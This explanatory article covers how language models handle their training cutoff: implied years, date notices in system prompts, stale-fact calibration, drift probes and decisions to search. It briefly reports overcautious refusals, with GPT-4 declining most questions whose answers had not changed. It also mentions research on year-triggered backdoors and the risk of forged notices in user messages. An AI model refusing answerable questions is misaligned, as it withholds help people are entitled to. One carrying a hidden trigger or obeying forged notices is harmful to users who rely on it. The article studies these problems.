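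Each edit shifted the year it targeted and barely affected the other. A separate experiment on the larger OLMo2-7B suggests why. In that model, a single direction in the internal activity at the year's last token controlled the tense. Replacing its value with the value from another year changed the verb's tense to match. The researchers found no consistent location for the stated year, and the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

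When prompted with target years from 1900 to 2250, a version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt stated the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched the target in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The paper's comparison across models lists 94.0% and 2.0% for what appears to be the same fine-tuned model.

Prompting may be more useful in practice than the 1.7%, or six of the 351 target years, makes it look. The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must have been among those twelve years. Prompting therefore worked for half of the targets within a few years of the training cutoff, which are the ones a deployed chatbot would need. It failed for every target year outside that range, such as 1900 and 2223, which a chatbot would need only for fiction or historical simulation.

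Other models varied a lot when given a year in the system prompt. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the year correctly every time, but the 27B model's verbs matched it in 53% of cases and the 9B model's in only 1%. Gemma3-27B, from Google, stated the right year in just 30% of cases. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a model's output fits that year.

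Verb tense is also only indirectly related to missed events. A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant. It used 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before post-training, the two OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for only 4% of prompts. For 81%, they gave a real but older answer. After post-training, they refused to answer 54% of prompts. These are small models, and the prompts gave no date, but the result suggests that a model's answer about the latest event can be out of date even relative to its own training data. The researchers did not test whether models with an outdated implied year are also more likely to deny recent events, so any link with the Maduro case is conjecture.

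### Which December?

When the context contains no date, a model has to guess what "now" means, and its guess can be very different from a person's. The online post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in its title. GPT-4.1 also answered that mammoths were still alive in December, that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on the 7th of December, and that the Black population of Alabama was "Enslaved" in June. It usually gave these answers with a probability close to 100%.

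The post's author queried the models directly, without a system prompt, and asked for one-word answers. GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini also gave such answers, though not equally often. GPT-4.1 did so more than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was the least likely to answer as a person would, but was more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?", which is a good answer here. The author did not run a systematic evaluation and described the post as low-effort.

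Several explanations could apply. Much of the text in the training data carries no date, so a model can't tell which June a writer meant. The one-word limit discourages the model from asking which year is meant, and some readers of the post suggested that it also makes the question look like part of a history exam. GPT-4.1's answers to another question fit that suggestion. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, it gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% for the 12th. Pearl Harbor was attacked on the 7th of December 1941, so the model may have filled in the year from the most famous event on that day. People also fill in missing years. One reader took the December in the post's title to be that of 2016, when Obama was about to leave office.

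A date in the context seems to help. One reader tried the questions with Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude's website, where the system prompt includes the date, and could not reproduce the odd answers. Another reader got a different kind of mistake from that model when asking about the Black population of Alabama in June. It correctly took this to mean June 2025, then said it had no specific information because June came after its January 2025 cutoff. The model got both dates right, but it treated a population figure, which changes slowly, as if it were news.

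### What developers tell their models

Developers can give a model both its training cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains that model's system prompt, dated 9 November 2026. The prompt puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026 and has a slot for the current date and time. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. For questions such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. Under the prompt, if a user mentions a later event that the model can't check, the model "neither confirms nor denies" the claim.

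This instruction tells the model to use the last row of the earlier example's table for anything after May 2026, Anthropic's more cautious "reliable" cutoff.

Anthropic supplements the general rule with information about specific events. In the same prompt, it tells Claude Opus 5 that it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt describes this notice as the model's only source of information about these events and instructs it to confirm them if asked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

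The earlier prompt for Claude 4.6 needed a similar notice for a much better-known fact. According to Willison, it stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Without this notice, the model would deny that he was president. Willison attributes the denials to the model's cutoff combined with its training on Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The true claim therefore resembled a false one in its training data, which is a stronger reason for denial than a missing record. Anthropic dropped the notice for Claude 4.7, which had a cutoff of January 2026.

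Notices like these work only for events that a developer has thought to include, and only where the prompt is present. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published prompt is one of several versions and that the company uses it in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompt does not apply to products that other companies build on Claude through the API, the interface for software developers, so those companies have to supply the date themselves. An earlier copy of the page says that the prompt provides the date at the start of every conversation, which leaves open whether the date is updated in a conversation that lasts for days.

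OpenAI appears to add the date to the prompt even for developers who use its API, according to users on its forum. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, some object because they want full control over what the model reads. Another thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reports that the built-in prompt also gives GPT-5.4 a cutoff of June 2024. The model repeated that date and declined to "state reliably" anything later, although one user got news from as late as June 2025 out of it without a web search. A user in *Stealth Model Swap?* got the same June 2024 date from GPT-5.5, a year before the cutoff that Jia measured for that model.

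These are users' reports, and a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence of what they contain. If the reports are right, the wrong date makes the model underestimate how recent its knowledge is, so it is less likely to wrongly deny real events but also less able to reject invented ones. Suppose someone asks GPT-5.4 about an invented coup in October 2024. With the right cutoff, the lack of any record would be good evidence that the coup never happened, and the probability in the earlier example would fall from 30% to under 1%. With a cutoff of June 2024, the model has to leave it at 30%.

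### The risk of believing too much

Training a model to accept whatever users say about recent events would stop it from denying real news, but it would also make the model accept invented events. In the example, 30 of every 100 surprising claims about the period after the cutoff are true. A model that accepted every claim would therefore be wrong 70 times in 100, compared with 30 times for a model that denied every claim.

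But the comparison depends on the assumed 30%. People often mention news to a chatbot because they have just read it. If 90 of the 100 claims were true, a model that denied them all would be wrong 90 times, and one that accepted them all would be wrong only 10 times. The share of true claims is probably higher in ordinary conversations, where most users are sincere, than in attempts to trick a model, where most claims may be false. A model usually can't tell which kind of conversation it is in.

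Some evidence, including Jia's test with false dates, suggests that models are easy to mislead about the date. The 94.6% success rate for prompting may also be a sign of this, since the model that accepts 2026 as the current year accepts 2223 just as readily. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* also cites research on models with hidden harmful behaviour that an attacker can trigger by changing the year.

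False notices are a related danger. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to confirm the export-control suspension because a notice in the system prompt describes it. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells the model to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic, because the user could have added it. The model therefore has to trust a notice based on where it appears, since a forged one could use the same words.

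Refusing to confirm or deny avoids both errors, but it isn't always the best response. The instruction does not distinguish a claim that a president has lost office, which happens regularly, from a claim that the Moon has disappeared. A missing record is not evidence for or against either event after the cutoff, but the model's other knowledge makes the second claim absurd, so neutrality is sensible only on the first.

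A model can also help without settling whether an event happened. If the woman in City A mentions that the council now requires a licence to rent out her flat, the model can say that it has no record of the change, explain how such licences usually work, and suggest that she check the council's current rules. That answer is useful if she is right and does little harm if she is wrong. Writing a news report on the new law at her request would be harder to justify, because the report would present her unchecked claim as fact.

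Anthropic published its prompt without figures on how often the instruction keeps the model from denying a true claim or lets it accept a false one. A fair test would have to measure both.

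## Why do confidence signals miss facts that have gone out of date?

A model given today's date can work out how long ago its training data ended, but it still has to identify which of its answers have gone out of date since then. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) uses Alaska as an example. Its capital will probably be the same in twenty years, but nobody can say who its governor will be. Ideally, a model asked about that year would be confident about the capital and unsure about the governor.

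A model's confidence comes from its training text. Each time a document names the governor, training adjusts the weights to make that name slightly more probable after a question about the office. If thousands of documents contain the same name, its probability can come close to 100%. This probability reflects how often and how consistently the name appeared, so it stays the same if the governor resigns the week after the training data ends.

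A model's confidence can partly reflect changes that happened before its training cutoff. For example, documents from different years name different teams for the basketball player LeBron James, and a model trained on all of them may be unsure about every team. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging. But if City A had never changed a permit rule before, the training data would contain no such disagreement about it.

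A model confabulates when it has learned little about a question. No answer has much support in its weights, so it produces something plausible. If researchers ask the question ten times with some randomness, the invented answers often vary, and several detection methods look for that variation. A stale answer, by contrast, tends to come out the same way every time. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that these methods therefore rate it as reliable.

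### The chance that a fact has survived

To be well calibrated today, a model would have to multiply two probabilities:

P(right now) = P(right at the cutoff) × P(still true now, if right at the cutoff)

A model's confidence is at best an estimate of the chance that it was right at the cutoff. Suppose it is 90% confident in the name of an office-holder, and this was accurate when its training data ended. Suppose also that people hold the office for five years on average and that a change is equally likely in every month. The chance that the answer is still true after t years is then e^(−t/5). After 18 months, the model's confidence should be

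0.90 × e^(−1.5/5) ≈ 0.90 × 0.741 ≈ 0.67

The result depends heavily on how long such facts usually last:

| Average duration of the fact | At the cutoff | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 55% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 years | 90% | 81% | 67% | 49% |
| 50 years | 90% | 89% | 87% | 85% |

All three answers start at 90%, so the model's confidence alone can't show which of them to doubt. The elapsed time also has to run from the date when the model's knowledge of the subject really ends. If that was a year before the stated cutoff, 30 months have passed instead of 18, and the figure for the five-year office falls to 55%. (The formula leaves out the small chance that a wrong answer has since become right, or that a former office-holder has returned.)

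A constant rate of change doesn't suit offices with fixed terms and scheduled elections. Suppose that when its training data ended, a model was 90% confident that Anna and Ben were each mayor of their cities, both with four-year terms. Anna had just taken office, so 18 months later she is very likely still mayor. If there is a 3% chance that she left early, the model's confidence should fall only to 87%. Ben's term ended during those 18 months and the law barred him from standing again, so the model's confidence that he is still mayor should be close to zero. A constant rate based on an average of four years in office gives 62% for both. If Ben had been allowed to stand again, the right figure would depend on his chance of winning, and it would drop on the day the new term began rather than gradually.

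To tell Anna from Ben, a model needs to know when each term started, and models don't reliably place facts in time. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 open models on TimeStress, a set of 2,003 past facts. They checked, for instance, whether a model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as president of the USA in 2011 than in 1998. The five most consistent models got between 78% and 87% of these comparisons right, but the best of them got every comparison right for only 11% of the facts.

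That standard is strict, since one mistake among hundreds of comparisons counts as a failure. But even where a model got at least 95% of the comparisons for a fact right, about 6% of the wrong dates it preferred were far from the correct period (for a four-year presidency, at least twelve years from the middle of the term). Models that made no mistakes with whole years often made some when the question named a month or a day.

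### Predicting how long an answer will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, used a second model to estimate the chance that a fact was still true. They trained BERT, a small language model, on past facts with known dates to predict how long a statement stays true. The version that worked best for calibration assigned a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.

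In the paper's example, someone asks a system from 2018 two questions in 2021. The system is 90% confident that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building. The duration model estimates a 5% chance that this has changed within three years, so the confidence drops to 85%. The system is also 80% confident that Pink sang the national anthem at the Super Bowl. The singer changes almost every year, so the estimated chance of a change is 90% and the confidence drops to 8%.

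Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, 157 of which had different answers in 2018 and 2021. Over that period, the accuracy of T5, a language model answering from its weights, fell from 36% to 17%. Its expected calibration error was 0.265 on the 2021 answers, and the duration model reduced it to 0.131. Perfect information about which answers had changed would have reduced it to 0.116.

Much of that improvement came from making T5 less confident overall. When the researchers spread the same total reduction in confidence evenly across all questions, the error was 0.180. The duration model did not improve T5's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which stayed at an AUC of 0.77. Even perfect information about the changes lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.75. One possible reason is that T5 could already give some of the new answers, since its original training text dated from April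 2019, according to Dhingra and colleagues.

The predicted durations were also rough. About 65% were within three years of the true value, but the average error was around eight years. Zhang and Choi did not account for when each fact became true, so their system would have treated Anna and Ben alike.

GPT-4 was far too cautious on the same questions. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

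A simpler approach is to ask only whether an answer can change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduces EverGreenQA, a dataset built from questions that people had put to a chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes, and wrote the correct answers. Most of the users' questions were mutable, so the researchers added 1,449 artificial evergreen ones, for a total of 4,757. They translated the questions from Russian into six other languages.

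Even this label can depend on current facts. An actor's list of films can normally grow only while the actor is alive, so a model has to know whether the actor has died to choose the right label.

The researchers gave 12 models ten examples and asked them to label the test questions. They scored the labels with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random labelling scored 0.637. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B did best, at about 0.87, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than random at 0.67, and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 were worse than random. The researchers also trained a small classifier on EverGreenQA. It scored 0.91, but it had the advantage of learning from questions and labels like those in the test.

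Several models could predict fairly accurately whether an answer was likely to change, but their confidence hardly reflected this. Pletenev and colleagues compared the labels with two measures of uncertainty in 11 of the models. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

They then tested whether combining the classifier's prediction with five measures of uncertainty would better predict which of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right. The test used six existing question sets and three scores. The best result used the classifier's prediction in 16 of the 18 combinations of question set and score, but the gains were usually small. The best AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on four question sets, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.02 on the other. On its own, the classifier's prediction had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance.

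The test may understate how much the label could help. Only about 10% of the questions in these sets had answers that could change over time, and some of the reference answers were out of date. For the city hosting the next Winter Olympics, one set still gave Beijing, which hosted them in 2022. A model that gave this outdated answer would have been marked right, so a label that correctly warned against it would have worsened the score.

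### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues looked inside the model for signs that a fact had changed. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. Their main score, AUROC (the AUC described above), is the chance that a changed fact scores higher than an unchanged one.

Their dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" The correct answers come from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database that records when each person took over and left. A fact counts as *drifted* if the person or organisation holding the position in the named year took over after the model's training cutoff.

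The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it began its answer. They trained the probe on about 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. Only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a drifted fact, so the probe could use the year in the question to help identify drifted facts. The researchers therefore used only those later years, which lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.07 on average.

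The table compares the probe with two measures of uncertainty. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers.

| Model | Cutoff used | Drift probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
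| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The paper also tests other confidence-based methods and earlier probes designed to detect falsehood or uncertainty. Every method not trained on drift labels averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models.

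In another experiment, the researchers gave two models with different training cutoffs identical questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. Each model had its own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probes detect what each model knows rather than some property of the question. They also argue that existing methods cannot detect drift "by construction", because models represent it separately from correctness and uncertainty.

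### How could a model register a change it never saw?

Suppose a football club sacks its coach a month after a model's training data ends. The model's weights are the same as they would be if the club had kept him, so the same question produces the same probe score in both cases. No probe can detect the sacking itself unless some sign of it reached the weights or the question.

The model could have been trained on news of a change if its training data ran past the cutoff that the researchers used. The partial cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues found make this plausible. A probe might then pick up traces of an event that supposedly happened too late for the model to know about.

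A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how likely a fact is to change. Football clubs replace their coaches often, while companies change owners rarely, and a model can learn this from older text. Suppose coaches last 1.5 years on average and owners last 20 (both figures are invented). With constant rates of change, 86% of the coaches and 14% of the owners will have changed three years after the cutoff. On an equal mix of the two, a rule that scored every coach high and every owner low would have an AUROC of 0.86. That is about as good as the probe's results on the Qwen and Gemma models, even though the rule uses no information about any particular club or company.

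The year in the question may also still help the probe, because even among years after the cutoff, a position is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. Comparing only positions of the same kind in the same year, such as two coaching jobs in 2025, would be a useful check.

The experiment with identical questions does not rule out these explanations. It included only facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, and the researchers trained each probe on labels based on its own model's cutoff. A probe could therefore pass by giving high scores to any volatile fact in the years after that cutoff. Adding coaches who kept their jobs between the two dates would make the test more informative. If the earlier model's probe also gave them high scores, it would be responding to expected change.

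Some of the paper's own evidence suggests this. When the researchers amplified a related direction in the models' internal activity as the models answered, outdated answers became less probable and the current office-holder usually became a more probable answer. Amplifying it had similar effects on other kinds of answer, so the researchers concluded that the direction reflects competition between possible office-holders rather than staleness specifically. A position that many people have held would plausibly produce more competition.

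Dhingra and colleagues had already found signs that models can learn how often facts change. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018, with the year written before each text, then asked them about later years. The models' uncertainty rose fastest for facts that change frequently. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative, but it suggests that the right training can make a model's confidence reflect how likely a fact is to have changed.

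The claim that confidence methods are inherently unable to detect outdated facts rests partly on weak geometric evidence. Each trained probe defines a direction in the model's internal activity, and the direction for drift (facts going out of date) is nearly perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty. But the trained directions for correctness and uncertainty are also nearly perpendicular to each other, although Elbadry and colleagues accept that these two properties are related. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore weak evidence that two signals are unrelated. When the researchers calculated the directions from simple averages instead, drift overlapped with uncertainty, with a cosine of up to 0.60 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). They attribute this overlap to other features that affect the averages.

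Another, more ordinary explanation for the confidence methods' near-chance scores is that the models confabulated on many questions about drifted facts and many about unchanged ones. Even a perfect confabulation detector would therefore struggle to tell the two kinds of fact apart.

By the paper's counts, 72% of the models' wrong answers about drifted facts were confabulations. Only 13% were stale answers as defined here, meaning that they named the person who held the post at the training cutoff. The other 15% named someone who had already left by then, as when Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. Elbadry and colleagues call this 15% "stale recall", but these answers were already wrong when the training data ended.

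Confidence was lower for "stale recall" of outdated facts than for correct answers, but not by enough to catch most of these errors. Average token entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for "stale recall" and 2.93 for confabulations. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the "stale recall" answers, and 31% of them were more confident than the median correct answer. A separate probe distinguished "stale recall" from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

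A more direct test would take only answers that were right at the cutoff and check whether the model is less confident in those that have since become false. The football coach example suggests that its confidence could be lower for those answers only to the extent that the changes were predictable.

It is also unclear how far the probe's results extend. The largest model had nine billion weights, and the researchers leave open whether the findings hold for frontier models. All four kinds of fact change on a definite date, whereas medical advice may change gradually as evidence builds up. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes warn in *Facts Fade Fast* that models with outdated medical knowledge can give outdated health advice.

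Training the probe also requires knowing which facts have changed. Elbadry and colleagues could label changes up to 2026 because their models' training data had ended years earlier. The developer of a new model can't yet label the changes that will happen after its training data ends. The developer could train a probe on changes that happened after an older model's cutoff and adapt it to the new model, but the paper does not test this.

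### Using expected change to decide when to search

A probe that measures only expected change could still be useful, because it would estimate the survival term that confidence leaves out. A system could then search whenever a fact was likely to have changed. Elbadry and colleagues write that using their drift signal this way gives comparable accuracy with less retrieval, but the first version of their paper contains no experiment or figures to support this.

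Zhang and Choi tested a similar rule with their duration model. T5 answered each question from its weights, and the system consulted a 2021 copy of Wikipedia only if the estimated chance that the answer had changed was at least 50%. The system answered 20.5% of the questions correctly and used retrieval for 45.7%. T5 got 17.4% right without retrieval and 19.6% when it always used the updated Wikipedia. The advantage over constant retrieval is only about three of the 322 questions, so the reduction in searches is the more convincing result.

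GPT-4o may already follow a rule of this kind. Pletenev and colleagues recorded whether it chose to search the web for each of 400 of their questions. Its choices had correlations of at least 0.66 with the evergreen labels and with their classifier's predictions, but at most 0.36 with any uncertainty measure they tried.

A rule based on expected change will miss unexpected changes. If City A had kept the same permit rule for decades, a duration model would probably predict that it would last much longer, and nothing would prompt the system to search even after the council voted to change it.

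## Does a model with web search know when to look?

A model with web search can look up the current governor in a few seconds, even if its training data names the previous one. But chatbots generally leave the model to decide when to search, and a model that treats its old answer as current has no reason to search. The decision therefore tests whether the model can recognize that its knowledge may be out of date.

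For the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, Amanda Caswell informally tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in September 2026 with five questions about recent events. With search turned on, Claude answered that the newest iPhones were the iPhone 17 series, though Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. But it correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. Caswell identifies the model as Claude 4.6, which came out months before the final, so the result must have come from outside its weights. Claude probably searched for some answers and not for others. The article doesn't report which answers involved a search, and five questions asked once each can't show how common the problem is.

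### Rules for deciding when to search

The simplest rule is to search every time. That takes time and money, and irrelevant results can lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly, so researchers have looked for ways to skip the searches a model doesn't need.

Many rules for deciding when to search use the model's confidence. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes several. FLARE, from 2023, triggers a search when a token's probability falls below a threshold. Rowen compares answers across languages and models, and SeaKR checks whether the model's internal states are consistent. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that rules based on uncertainty gave better answers than constant retrieval while averaging less than one search per question. They still fell short of an ideal rule that triggers a search for exactly the questions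 the model would otherwise get wrong. They also trigger no search when the model is confident in a stale answer.

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching when a question's subject is obscure, as measured by how often people view its Wikipedia page. Models remember famous subjects better, so this avoids searches on questions they can probably answer. But facts about famous subjects can also go out of date. Anne Hidalgo, for example, stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. A rule based on how likely a fact is to have changed, such as one using the drift probe, would handle such cases better.

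The fourth approach is to let the model decide when to search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a special marker when its draft is uncertain, and the system then fetches documents. Today's chat assistants work similarly, with search as one of several tools the model can call.

### Too many searches and too few

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' own decisions about when to search with never searching, always searching, and a perfect rule that searches only when searching improves the answer. The models had to describe 500 subjects from real chat logs. The table gives their scores out of 1, with the share of questions for which they searched in brackets.

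| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the perfect rule but scored no better than without search, so it was apparently searching on the wrong questions. The comparison is a little unfair because the perfect rule selects the better of two answers, one with search and one without, after both are known. Some of its advantage is therefore luck, especially for GPT-5.5, whose answers varied from run to run.

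Searching also made some descriptions worse. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 150 highly accurate descriptions without searching, and 48 of them got worse when it searched. Of the other 350, 154 improved. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activity to predict when a model needed help, and these generally did better than the models' own reports. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, because that also depends on what the search engine returns.

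A model may recognise that it needs a tool and still not use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds that four models' decisions about whether to use a tool did not match their actual need on 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions, and attributes part of the mismatch to this failure. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a related failure in which agents keep querying sources they have already judged useless.

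Commercial models differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four of them the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers then reran those prompts with search turned off. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29.

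Developers' instructions explain only part of the differences in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, which was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

All four models scored higher on the prompts where they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether searching would have improved the answers. The comparison also could not reveal when a model had confidently given an outdated answer without searching.

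Needless searching can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know". Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

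They measured the expense as the cost per correct response, counting a correct abstention as a correct response:

cost per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The average rose from 382 to 765 when models could search. For o4-mini, the first search helped a lot and accuracy peaked at about seven searches. Further searches, up to a limit of 19, added cost without improving accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that models mistake an unanswerable question for one they haven't searched hard enough. Documents mostly record what people know, and only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for the unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable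 questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

Whether a search is needless can depend on the date. One of the unanswerable questions is who won the 2030 World Cup. Searching for the answer is pointless in 2026 but will make sense after the final. *SAAS* (2026) describes training methods that reward a model for relying on its own knowledge first and searching only when that knowledge is insufficient. If the facts used in training never change, such a reward might also teach a model to skip searches it will need later, though this is conjecture.

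### Questions that ask for current facts

Models are fairly good at recognising that they need to search when the question makes this plain. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a particular company. (The figures come from tests in August 2026, for a later version of the paper.) Kale didn't tell the models to search, but the questions used the present tense and cues such as "currently". In an always-search comparison, a separate program ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

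| Model | Questions on which the model searched | Correct, model decides | Correct, always search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

GPT-5 skipped the search on 7.9% of the questions, and every answer given without a search was wrong. Better decisions about when to search could therefore have closed at most about 8 points of its 19.5-point gap. The rest came from poorly worded queries, bad sources and mistakes in using the results, or from the different search engine.

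Kale also asked 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs and had the models state their confidence. With search available, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident. Overconfidence alone can't produce an error of 0.17 at that accuracy, because claiming 100% confidence in every answer would give an error of only 0.093. Either GPT-5 was underconfident on some questions or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different sets of questions. If calibration does change when search is available, a confidence threshold chosen without search may be wrong for a system with search.

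### Requests that never mention the fact

Many requests depend on current facts that the user doesn't ask about. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. Asked about the museum by name, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched, found that the museum was closed and suggested alternatives. But when it was asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

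They call the first kind of question a direct probe and the second an indirect probe. A probe here is a test question, not a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Comparing the two separates a model's ability to find a change from its ability to realise it should look for one.

The benchmark uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from official posts, all taken from Wikidata and dated February to June 2026. One is the death of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare on 5 March. The direct probe asks whether he is alive. In the indirect probe, someone compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages wants to invite veteran British computer scientists known for criticising early design flaws to write a new foreword. Hoare was an obvious choice until he died. A model fails if it suggests inviting him, though it may mention him as a historical figure.

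A model might leave Hoare out by chance, without knowing that he had died. To rule this out, the researchers first gave each model every indirect request three times with search disabled, and kept a request for that model only if it recommended the person all three times. Every model's score without search was therefore zero. The researchers then tested each model on up to 200 requests of each kind, each about a different event.

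This makes the test deliberately hard. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the filter on only 935 of 10,390 candidate requests about deaths, or 9%. The results cover cases in which the ineligible person is the model's standard suggestion, so they don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Search could also lead the model to name other people instead, without revealing the death. That seems to have been uncommon, since most of the accepted answers still mentioned the person, typically with a note about the change.

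The researchers tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. Low effort usually meant switching off step-by-step reasoning. Six models ran with their own search systems, and all eight ran with the same search tool in a "shared" set-up. With the models' own search, the median drop from direct to indirect accuracy on deaths was 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For ended terms of office, the drops were 18.7 and 15.0 points.

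The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with the direct probe first and the indirect probe second.

| Model and search | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Ended terms, low effort | Ended terms, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, own | 96.0 → 58.5% | 96.5 → 69.0% | 97.7 → 84.6% | 96.0 → 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, shared | 96.5 → 26.5% | 97.0 → 60.0% | 96.0 → 90.9% | 100 → 91.4% |
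| GPT-5.4, own | 99.0 → 57.5% | 100 → 92.0% | 86.0 → 76.5% | 98.5 → 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4, shared | 99.5 → 35.5% | 100 → 94.5% | 96.5 → 83.5% | 99.5 → 94.0% |

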